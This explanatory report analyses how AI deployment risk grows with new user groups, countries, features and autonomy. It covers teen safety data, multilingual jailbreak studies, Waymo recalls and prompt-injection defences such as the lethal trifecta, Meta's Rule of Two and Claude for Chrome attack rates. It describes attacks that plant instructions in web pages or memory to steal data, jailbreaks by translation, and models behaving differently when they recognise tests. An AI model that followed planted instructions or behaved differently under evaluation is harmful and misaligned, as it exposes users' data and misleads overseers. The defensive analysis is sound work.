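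OpenAI's own tests show better results, but they measure something narrower. The August system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, included the company's first evaluations specific to under-18s. On deliberately difficult prompts, the new main model avoided prohibited content in 98.7% of cases about self-harm and 80.8% of cases about eating disorders. A reply that avoids prohibited content can still fail to mention a doctor. In separate simulated conversations about self-harm, not specific to teenagers, 90.1% of replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI saw no similar decline in live experiments and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

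Changes to the system can outweigh growth in the number of vulnerable users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of inadequate replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If that reduction held while the user base grew by a quarter, the total number of inadequate replies would still fall by more than half. But the estimate depends on OpenAI's definition of an adequate reply, and clinicians rating replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

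### Character.AI and the legal pressure

Some developers have narrowed the envelope instead. Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of such chat a day. It also introduced age checks and kept other functions for teenagers, such as making stories and videos with characters. In the formula's terms, Character.AI tried to remove a class of situations for one group of users instead of lowering the chance of failure in each situation.

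Character.AI was under legal pressure. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, had sued it in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its characters, and other families also sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle several of these cases. OpenAI faces similar claims. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counted seven lawsuits over psychological harm filed against it in 2025. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reported that by October 2026 at least a dozen lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT fed delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide.

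The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors, which Fortune (2025) reported alongside objections to OpenAI's plans for erotic content. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on the law, argues that such rules focus more on disclosures and documents than on how a chatbot behaves with a distressed teenager. An operator could comply with them while using a model that misses indirect signs of suicide risk half the time.

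### Access or exclusion

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work, and to treat anyone not verified as an adult as a minor. One reason it gives is that a suicide cannot be undone, while teenagers can find help with algebra elsewhere. It also worries that advertised protections give parents false confidence. Torney and Radesky, writing for the same organisation on the day of the August launch, supported separate versions for minors in principle. The organisation called for exclusion later, after the test results.

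Some excluded teenagers would probably return with a false birth date and get the adult version. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI for companionship and 13% used it for emotional support. At the failure rates from Mock and colleagues, exclusion would increase the total number of failures if more than about 63% of teenagers' conversations continued on the adult version (27.1 divided by 43.3). Strict identity checks would keep that share lower but reduce adults' privacy, as already described. The calculation treats all failures as equally harmful and leaves out teenagers who move to a different chatbot.

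It also ignores the benefits of access. OpenAI argues that a chatbot can help students who have nobody at home to explain their homework, though its announcement mentions only "promising gains" without figures. For people in distress, the alternative may be no help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes people turning to chatbots in a mental health crisis when they face barriers to human services. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* points to long waits for support and to the link between suicidal thoughts and the feeling of being a burden on others. Someone who feels that way might confide in a chatbot before a friend. The central question in the dispute is whether this leads them to a person who can help or replaces that person. Answering it would take studies that follow users over time, not audits that count replies.

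OpenAI presents age prediction partly as a way to give adults more freedom, because a developer that cannot tell adults from minors must either restrict everyone or expose minors to adult material. The classifier's accuracy is therefore central for a general chatbot. A narrower product has easier options. The payments company could let 16-year-olds check a balance, pass any conversation about distress or debt to trained staff, and require proof of age only for credit, where it would probably need to check identity anyway.

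## Geography: new laws, languages, cultures and physical environments

If the payments company opens in Poland, its assistant could fail there even with customers much like the Irish volunteers. Polish law may forbid something the assistant does, its Polish may be worse than its English, and it may refer people to services that don't exist there. A self-driving car or robot would also have to handle different streets and weather. These changes usually come together, but before launching in a new country, a developer can test thoroughly for some of them and hardly at all for others.

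### Law

All 50 US states require traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median. Education Week (2026) reports that the rule varies by state on four-lane roads and roads with a median. A driverless taxi that passes a stopped school bus from the opposite direction on such a road may therefore obey the law in one state and break it in another, though the danger to a child crossing the road is the same in both.

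Chatbots also face different rules in different countries. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to suspend its service because of risks to children. The order applied only in Italy. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the Garante then found that Replika's developer, Luka, had no legal basis for processing users' data and no system for checking their ages. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, adds that the privacy policy existed only in English and that Luka made several corrections after the ban. Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, lists the resulting €5 million fine with the date 10 April 2025.

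The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies throughout the European Union. Each member state has its own authority to enforce it, and Insurance Journal describes Italy's as one of the most proactive. A lawyer could have spotted the missing age checks before launch, but it would have been much harder to predict which authority would object and when. The fine came more than two years after the suspension, so a first year without enforcement action in a new country is weak evidence that a product complies with its laws.

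A developer can also enter a country without the function that causes the legal difficulty. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in self-driving cars on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that the driver is there because the companies used a private hire licence, which requires a person in the driver's seat who is ready to intervene and remains responsible for the journey.

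Withholding a function limits what the developer learns. A year of safe rides with drivers aboard would support adding more such rides much more strongly than it would support removing the drivers, unless the companies worked out what each car would have done if its driver had not stepped in. Likewise, if the payments company switched off memory in Italy while its lawyers studied the rules, a good year there would not show that memory was safe for Italian customers.

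### Language

In 2023 Yong and colleagues found that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data could get it past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) cites this result, and a similar one by Deng and colleagues, as background to its comparison of refusals in English and Somali. The two earlier results suggested that models comply with harmful requests more often in languages with less training data, but newer experiments do not fully fit this pattern.

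*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on equivalent prompts in English and other languages. When a prompt disguised a harmful request, for instance as a long role play, the models refused more often in several languages than in English. Llama's refusal rate was 27.8 percentage points higher in Bengali, and Qwen's was 41.1 points higher in Bengali and 40.0 points higher in Hindi. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the difference, because a judging model rated 99.7% of the translated prompts as keeping their original intent.

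The paper suggests that this apparent improvement in safety arose because the models were worse at following the disguise. When they did not refuse, their replies outside English scored 51 out of 100 for harmfulness (Llama) and 55 (Qwen), compared with 73 in English for both. Part of that gap is an artefact of the study's 768-token cap on replies. Tokens are word fragments, and other scripts need more of them than English, so the cap cut more of those replies short. It had little effect on the refusal rates, because models usually refuse in their first few sentences.

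If the models are safer in Hindi only because they understand it less well, the next upgrade could remove the protection. Suppose Qwen refused 40% of disguised requests in English and 80% in Hindi. These rates are invented, but the 40-point gap between them was measured. If refusals score zero and the remaining answers average 73 for harmfulness in English and 55 in Hindi, the overall averages would be about 44 (0.6 × 73) in English and 11 (0.2 × 55) in Hindi. If a new version handled Hindi as well as English, the Hindi average could rise to about 44 even if no one weakened a safeguard.

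Adapting a test to a new language takes more than translation. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares English prompts with direct translations and with versions adapted to the local culture. Apertus-8B, an open model, gave more harmful replies to the adapted versions than to the direct translations in every language shown, while the other models gave fewer in most languages. A developer therefore can't estimate the failure rate in Polish by applying a standard correction to the English rate.

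Refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety, because a model can achieve a low rate of harmful replies by refusing every request. *How I Aligned Your Model* therefore pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones and counts refusals of the harmless ones as errors. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) separately records whether the model refused and whether its reply was harmful. Recording both matters most in languages the model handles poorly, where it may misunderstand a dangerous question and answer a different one. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor harmful, but it should not count as a working safeguard.

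Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examines this by varying both the language and the signs that a prompt belongs to a test. The study tested four models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages, and collected 47,880 replies. If a model recognised tests more easily in English than in Hindi, its English results would overstate its safety more than its Hindi results would, and some of the apparent gap between the two languages would come from the test.

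The number of conversations in each language matters too. Suppose 0.5% of the payments assistant's customers write in Somali. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five in Somali. If all 1,000 were clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% for the whole sample but 45% for Somali. To meet Zhao's illustrative threshold of 2.5% in every language, the company would need 119 clean conversations in each, or 3,570 for thirty languages. It would have to seek out speakers of the rarer languages, because random sampling would take far too long to find enough of them.

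### Culture

A reply can be lawful and fluent but still wrong for the user's location. If a customer in Dublin mentions suicide, giving 988, the American crisis line, would be a mistake. A grader who checks only whether the reply names a hotline would miss it. Crisis services also differ in opening hours and staff languages, and their details change, so someone has to keep the list of services up to date after launch.

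Norms are harder to list. Suppose a man asks the payments assistant how to move money out of his mother's account. Where adult children routinely manage their parents' finances, he is probably running an errand. Elsewhere, bank staff might treat the same request as a possible sign of financial abuse. The wording of the request would not show which response is right, so an assistant tuned to the first setting could miss abuse in the second, and one tuned to the second could insult many well-meaning sons in the first.

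Several stages of local evaluation therefore need people who know the place. They write new test cases or adapt old ones, so that a request about a forged tax letter, for example, names an authority that exists there. Then they check the translations. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers reviewed a small sample in each language for accuracy, fluency and cultural relevance, and checked whether the translation had kept the harmful intent.

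Evaluators who test a model in a new language also have to check the grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise that tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Another language model graded the replies, then human annotators did the same, so that the researchers could measure how often the two disagreed. The human check probably matters most in the languages that models know least well. If the grading model overlooks half the harmful replies in Somali and few in English, the assistant will look safer in Somali than it is.

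### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. This at first looks like a failure to adapt to new cities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta documented six (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

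Waymo gave a different explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes wrongly classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The recall covered all 3,067 vehicles capable of driverless operation with the affected software, not just those in two cities.

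On this account, the system changed rather than the geography. Location may still have affected how many violations were recorded, because Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. A city without them could have had similar violations and recorded few. The release also spread soon after the start of the school year, when encounters with school buses were rising anyway.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, but the fix did not end the problem. Austin's count stood at 19 by 24 November, when Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times. By late January, the count had reached 23, according to Education Week. It rose more slowly over this period, but the period included only a few school weeks.

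One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils on a four-lane road. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. It is unclear whether the assistant's distance from Texas mattered, since the question concerned the bus's lights and not Texas law.

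Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of such violations that school year and that officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers. People also drove far more miles in the city, so these counts do not show that Waymo's cars did better. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each group encountered stopped buses.

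On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, while the period since then contains perhaps 38 school weeks. At a constant rate, about four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix. A majority therefore shows that the fix was incomplete, but not how much it helped. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a citation requires somebody to see the violation and pursue it.

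### Preparing for London and Tokyo

Waymo repeated several stages of testing and training when it took its driving system to London. According to Leggett (2026), people began driving its cars around the city in December 2025, and the software began driving in April 2026 with trained specialists still behind the wheel. Waymo (2026) says it also tested the cars on closed courses and used the first tens of thousands of miles to train the software in a simulated London.

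The company learns about streets, signs and markings from the miles people drive, but those miles do not test the software's decisions, because a person is driving. That testing begins when the software drives and a specialist only supervises. Each time the specialist takes over, the company has a possible failure to study.

Waymo also relies on its record of 170 million driverless miles in the United States. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that such evidence would apply to London's complex road network. Witnesses had told the committee about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and awkward encounters with emergency services. The committee also objected that the vehicles on trial could not take wheelchairs and would have no driver to help older or disabled passengers, problems that more miles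 of safe driving would not solve.

Getting permission to operate in a new place is a separate process. Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless passenger services on 15 May 2026, but by early September no operator had completed the scheme's first stage in London, as Popa reports. The national government needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, to issue a permit there, and the authority had not said when it would publish its guidance. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay on technical problems and on conflict within Transport for London and at City Hall.

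Tokyo is following a similar sequence. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reports that Waymo and two Japanese partners have run trials in seven of the city's wards since April 2025, with drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu on board. The partners expect the fleet to eventually reach about 100 cars.

### What a developer can test before entry

| Change | Testable before entry | Likely to appear only after entry |
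|---|---|---|
| Law | Written rules, permit conditions, required documents | How an authority interprets the rules and when it acts |
| Language | Harmful replies, errors and needless refusals on prepared prompts | Slang, mixed languages and the subjects people raise most |
| Culture | Details of local services, cases that local reviewers think of | Customs the reviewers took for granted, and what people do with the advice |
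| Physical environment | Maps, sensors and common manoeuvres, with a person ready to intervene | Rare weather, seasonal events and unusual combinations of them |

Language is the easiest of these to test from a distance. A tester in Dublin can send the assistant the same message a customer in Warsaw would send, whereas nobody can fully reproduce a Tokyo road junction. But testers tend to write tidy sentences in one language, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites earlier work in which models handled the same content differently when the writer switched between languages. The company will only see how its Polish customers write once they start using the assistant.

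Legal risk in a new country depends largely on whether the authorities act before or after launch. London's permit scheme exposes some disagreements before a driverless car carries a passenger, whereas Replika was already serving Italian users when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, objected. A company entering a country without a permit scheme could ask the regulator for its view beforehand, although it may not get a binding answer.

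Some physical hazards are seasonal, so a short trial in a new city can miss them. A robotaxi service that opened in an American city in June could run for two months without meeting many school buses, and an excellent record over that period would be weak evidence of how it handles them. Floods are less predictable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, and the recall covered both generations of the driving system then in use. A stage in a new city should ideally last a full year, and for hazards that do not occur in a typical year, the company will have to rely on simulation or experience from elsewhere.

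## Feature set: tools, browsing and persistent memory

In March the payments assistant could only write text, so a wrong sentence about a refund did harm only if somebody acted on it. A *tool* is a function that the model triggers by writing a request in a fixed format, which ordinary software then carries out. Once the assistant has a refund tool, the same mistake moves money without anyone having to act on it. The model may be wrong no more often than before, but h(s), the harm per failure, has risen.

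The March assistant read only what customers typed. An assistant that opens web pages, emails or attachments also reads text by strangers, some of whom may want to misuse it. In *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in material a model reads, hoping the model will follow them. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who explains that models can't reliably judge the importance of instructions by their origin. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens.

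Memory, the third addition, carries information from one session into later ones. If the assistant wrongly notes that a customer has agreed to paperless statements, it may act on that note for months. It can also store a planted instruction this way.

Connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox or a sales database, also belong on this axis because they change what the model can reach. In September 2026, Anthropic launched a plugin for the sales software Salesforce that brings a seller's accounts and pending deals into Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A browser extension reaches further. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes one that lets Claude use the user's existing logins to work in internal dashboards, old systems and suppliers' portals that have no connector. Even a careful review of a company's connectors therefore won't show everything a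 browser agent will be able to reach.

### The lethal trifecta

Some features are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attack needs all three, because the attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the model to read the private data and send it out.

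Suppose the payments company adds account look-up in May, web browsing in June and outgoing email in July. A reviewer who considers each feature alone could reasonably approve all three. By July, however, text on a web page could lead the assistant to look up a customer's account and email the details to a stranger. Adding email made this possible, although it is probably the most ordinary of the three features.

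It isn't always obvious which properties a feature brings:

| Feature | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account look-up | Yes | Some, since whoever sends money writes the payment reference | No |
| Reading public web pages | No | Yes | Possibly, since opening a page sends a request to its owner |
| Mailbox connector that can send | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browser control with the user's logins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
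| Memory | Yes | Only if the notes draw on outside material | No |

A mailbox connector has all three properties of the trifecta by itself, and so does a browser. Ten connectors with one property each can form 120 different groups of three, so a developer would do better to keep a running record of which properties are present than to test every combination.

Willison's collected posts on the trifecta (2025) include a practical demonstration of this danger. The security firm PromptArmor used a web page to get the model in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through the tool's browser.

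### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar idea into a design rule. Within a session, an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs (A), have access to sensitive systems or private data (B), or change state or communicate externally (C). Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase, so the rule addresses sabotage and fraud as well as theft. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces Meta's condition that the rule should apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. According to samsen-knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two*, a person has to approve the agent's actions if a task needs all three.

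Meta's own example, an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies, has all three. So do many of the agents people most want. For these agents, the rule relies on human supervision and doesn't provide a design that is safe without it.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed the rule as a hard boundary, after a period in which AI companies had suggested that they could fix prompt injection. A hard boundary has a real advantage here. If the payments assistant has no way to send email, no wording on a web page can make it send one, and the company doesn't need to estimate how persuasive the wording is.

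But Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates the protection the rule gives. A stranger's text could still lead an agent with A and C, but no private data, to post abuse, delete public files or place orders. An agent with B and C is safe from injection only if its inputs really are trustworthy, and the payment reference in the table above shows how easily a developer could misjudge that. Even with perfect inputs, such an agent can refund the wrong customer.

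The restriction to a single session is another weakness once an agent has memory. On Monday, the assistant could read a web page and store a note based on it, with no access to accounts. On Tuesday, with browsing off, it could read the note, look up an account and send an email. Each session has only two properties, but the stranger's text has still reached a session that can read private data and send it out. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat Monday's notes as untrusted on Tuesday, or stop Monday's session from writing to memory.

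### Claude for Chrome, from 1,000 users to every paid plan

A browser agent that uses its owner's logins has all three properties by design. Anthropic still released one, in stages, relying on defences that make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first stage, which began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Max, an expensive paid plan. Anthropic had tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

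The mitigations included better standing instructions and a ban on some categories of website, including financial services, so the payments company's own site would probably have been blocked. Anthropic ran the tests in an autonomous mode, but by default the extension asked users before taking high-risk actions. Willison (2025) nevertheless called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

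Anthropic hoped that the pilot would reveal real attacks that its own tests lacked. A developer can learn a lot about ordinary use from a pilot of this size, but probably little about how often attacks succeed. Suppose each of the 1,000 users gave Claude 20 tasks a week and one task in 100,000 encountered a real prompt injection. In the three weeks before the first expansion, users would have encountered an average of 0.6 attacks in total. With so few attacks, the pilot would probably have had no incidents whether 1% or 50% of attacks succeeded. Evidence about the success rate had to come from people attacking the system deliberately.

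Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record how access then grew:

| Date in 2025 | Who had access | Some of the features added |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading pages, clicking and navigating |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue in a background tab, saved prompts |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs, a new default model |
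| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and plans that Claude completes without asking again |
| 18 December | All paid plans, in beta | Recorded workflows, control from Claude's desktop app and coding tool |

Every expansion of access also brought new features. Scheduled tasks, like memory, make a session's effects last, because a badly worded task will run again next week.

Before the November expansion, Anthropic tested the extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% succeeded with the safeguards from the original pilot, and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. Anthropic said it drew on this result in deciding to expand, but warned that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

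The extension became generally available on all paid plans in 2026, when Claude also gained the ability to act without approval for every step. By then Anthropic had retired its original test, on which no attack succeeded against its current models, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). On the new test, attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025. Those safeguards stopped about a twentieth of the new attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although in November they had appeared to stop more than four-fifths of successful attacks.

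The two tests also differ in the model's reasoning settings and in how Anthropic graded the results, so the twelvefold gap between 1.4% and 16.7% doesn't reflect better attacks alone. Still, it suggests that the figure behind the November expansion greatly understated the risk from attacks that skilled people would soon be able to write. Anthropic had also improved its defences by general availability. With all of them on, no attack in the new test succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

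### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic currently trains the model to recognise injections and adds two checks. Small classifiers called probes scan web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them, and another classifier checks each action against the user's request. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) argues that an attack would have to defeat the incoming and outgoing checks independently. If each check missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% would if they missed the same attacks. The developer therefore has to measure how much their mistakes overlap to know how much the second check helps.

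The card gives separate rates for different features. The figures below are shares of all attempts, with the models' extended reasoning on. The safeguards are the probes and, in the browser test, the action classifier.

| Test | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no injection safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
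| Controlling a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Coding, earlier attacker, 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, same 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The last two rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan, the security firm that built it, trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. With that version, the figure for Opus 5 with probes rose almost fifty-fold, from 0.39% to 18.21%. Someone who had seen only the first figure might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

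Fable 5.1's coding results also reveal a conflict between safeguards. A classifier meant to stop dangerous hacking requests passes some of them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, it did so for about 64% of requests. Attacks succeeded only through the older model, never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The requests it kept may have been easier, so the newer model might not have resisted the rest. Developers still have to test the whole product, because a safeguard against one danger can send requests to a component that is weaker against another.

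Comparisons between developers are harder to make. In the most direct one, Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, drawn from public competitions that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) helped to run with OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government institutes. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

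TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, hidden in material that reached the model through a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time. A chatbot that reads only what its user types avoids indirect attacks, which were the more successful kind in these tests. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

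The riskiest feature can also change over time. VentureBeat compared February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model controlled a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded in 78.6% of cases (57.1% with safeguards). By September, with newer models and a better coding attacker, coding had become the more vulnerable setting, and attacks through screen control rarely succeeded. A company that decided in February to allow only coding agents would have relied on a risk ranking that reversed about half a year later.

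A particular user's chance of losing data depends on how often agents encounter attacks, as well as on these percentages. If the payments assistant opened a million web pages a week and one in 100,000 contained an injection, it would encounter ten attacks a week. About one a week would succeed at a success rate of 11.2%, and about one every eight months at 0.3%. But attackers would have a reason to plant more injections as the assistant became a more valuable target, so a lower success rate doesn't guarantee fewer thefts.

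### Why a fixed test set does not bound an attacker

The rule of three works only if the test cases resemble the cases that arise later. That assumption is reasonable for routine refund questions, but an attacker looks for cases the test left out.

Let s(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds. A test and an attacker then arrive at different quantities:

**test result ≈ the average of s(a) over the attacks in the set**

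**attacker's result ≈ the largest s(a) among the attacks they can find**

Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks, of which 999 never work and one works 90% of the time. The average success rate is only 0.09%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can send it to a thousand inboxes and expect 900 successes. If the test omits that attack, the measured rate is zero.

More test cases of the same kind won't solve this. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the share of scenarios with a successful attack would be about 2.3% for new scenarios from the same source, but the result gives no limit for a source the test never sampled. Gray Swan's benchmark shows the same problem on a small scale. The attack success rate against Opus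 5 after 15 tries was 2.0% on the earlier set and 4.8% after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, although the later figure also includes responses by fallback models.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier to defend against over time. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library used to train later models and safeguards, so a falling success rate on known attacks partly measures how well Anthropic has learned from them. Anthropic also reports the Gray Swan results only for models that the competitions did not target, because people tailor their attacks to the models they are given. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is therefore the success rate of attacks written for other models, and attackers targeting Fable 5.1 itself would probably succeed more often.

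Repeated attempts help the attacker too, though less than they would if each try were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 4.5 on a single try 4.7% of the time, within ten tries 33.6% of the time and within 100 tries 63% of the time. With independent tries, the last figure would be over 99%. Evidently some situations resist nearly every attack while others fail after a few attempts, and a developer can learn more from knowing which ones fail than from the average success rate.

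Tests with an adaptive attacker, one who revises attacks after seeing the results, come closer to measuring the second quantity, but they can overstate it. Gray Swan trained its stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios used to test it, and the attacker had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely know the target so well and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair objection to treating 12.80% as a forecast, but it is weaker for a popular product, which an attacker can buy and practise on in private before targeting anyone else's account.

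### Memory across sessions

A test that starts each conversation with an empty account can't detect a failure that only appears across two sessions. Suppose the payments assistant stores a false note in one conversation in 1,000. After 100 conversations each, nearly 10% of customers would have at least one false note. If the assistant reads each note in the next 50 conversations, a single false note has 50 chances to do harm, and those failures will be correlated. A developer who counts errors per conversation would see the original mistake but could miss the later failures it causes.

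The most informative experiment is a paired comparison in which the same model answers the same prompts with and without stored notes about the user, and everything else stays fixed. To measure agreement with the user, the testers would choose questions with known answers, put the user's mistaken opinion in the notes, and count how often the model switches to it. For privacy, they would fill the notes with personal facts, ask for a letter that needs only one of them, and count how many of the others appear in the letter. For safety, they would repeat dangerous requests with notes that make the user seem more trustworthy or more vulnerable.

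Pairing each question's answers with and without memory makes small effects easier to see. Suppose a model gets 60 of 1,000 answers wrong without memory and 90 wrong with it. With memory, 40 answers became wrong and 10 became right. If memory made no difference, changes in either direction should be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would arise by chance about once in 40,000 experiments. The developer could also learn from the 40 new errors which kinds of note cause trouble.

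Information about the user can make a model safer. But the prompt in Mock and colleagues' study also asked for extra care, so a memory that recorded only "aged 15" might help much less than that prompt did.

Memory can also make a rare kind of leak likely for a single customer. If it holds 20 private facts that are irrelevant to the customer's letters, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any given letter, 50 letters will produce one leak on average.

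Developers can limit what the model stores. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to work across ordinary chat and Cowork, its product for longer tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Users can see, edit or delete what Claude remembers. Memory is on by default for the free and individual paid plans and off by default for organisations. It leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. Leaving out these topics reduces the harm from a leak, but it also removes information that could prevent harm. For example, a teenager might mention having been treated for an eating disorder in one conversation and ask for a diet plan in another. An assistant that does not store health information may handle the request as an ordinary one.

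## Autonomy and action permissions

A new tool changes what an assistant can do, but the developer still decides how freely the assistant may use it. The developer can widen the assistant's *permissions* and its *autonomy* separately. Permissions cover the actions the assistant may take and the data and systems it may reach. Autonomy is how far the assistant proceeds without a person approving or interrupting it.

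Suppose the payments company also has a coding agent, which maintains the software behind refunds:

| | An engineer approves each action | Nobody approves in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide permissions** | The agent can change the live customer database, but only after an engineer confirms each command | The agent changes the live database at 3 a.m. and the engineer reads about it at nine |
| **Narrow permissions** | The agent can edit only test files, and an engineer confirms each edit | The agent edits test files all night and can reach nothing else |

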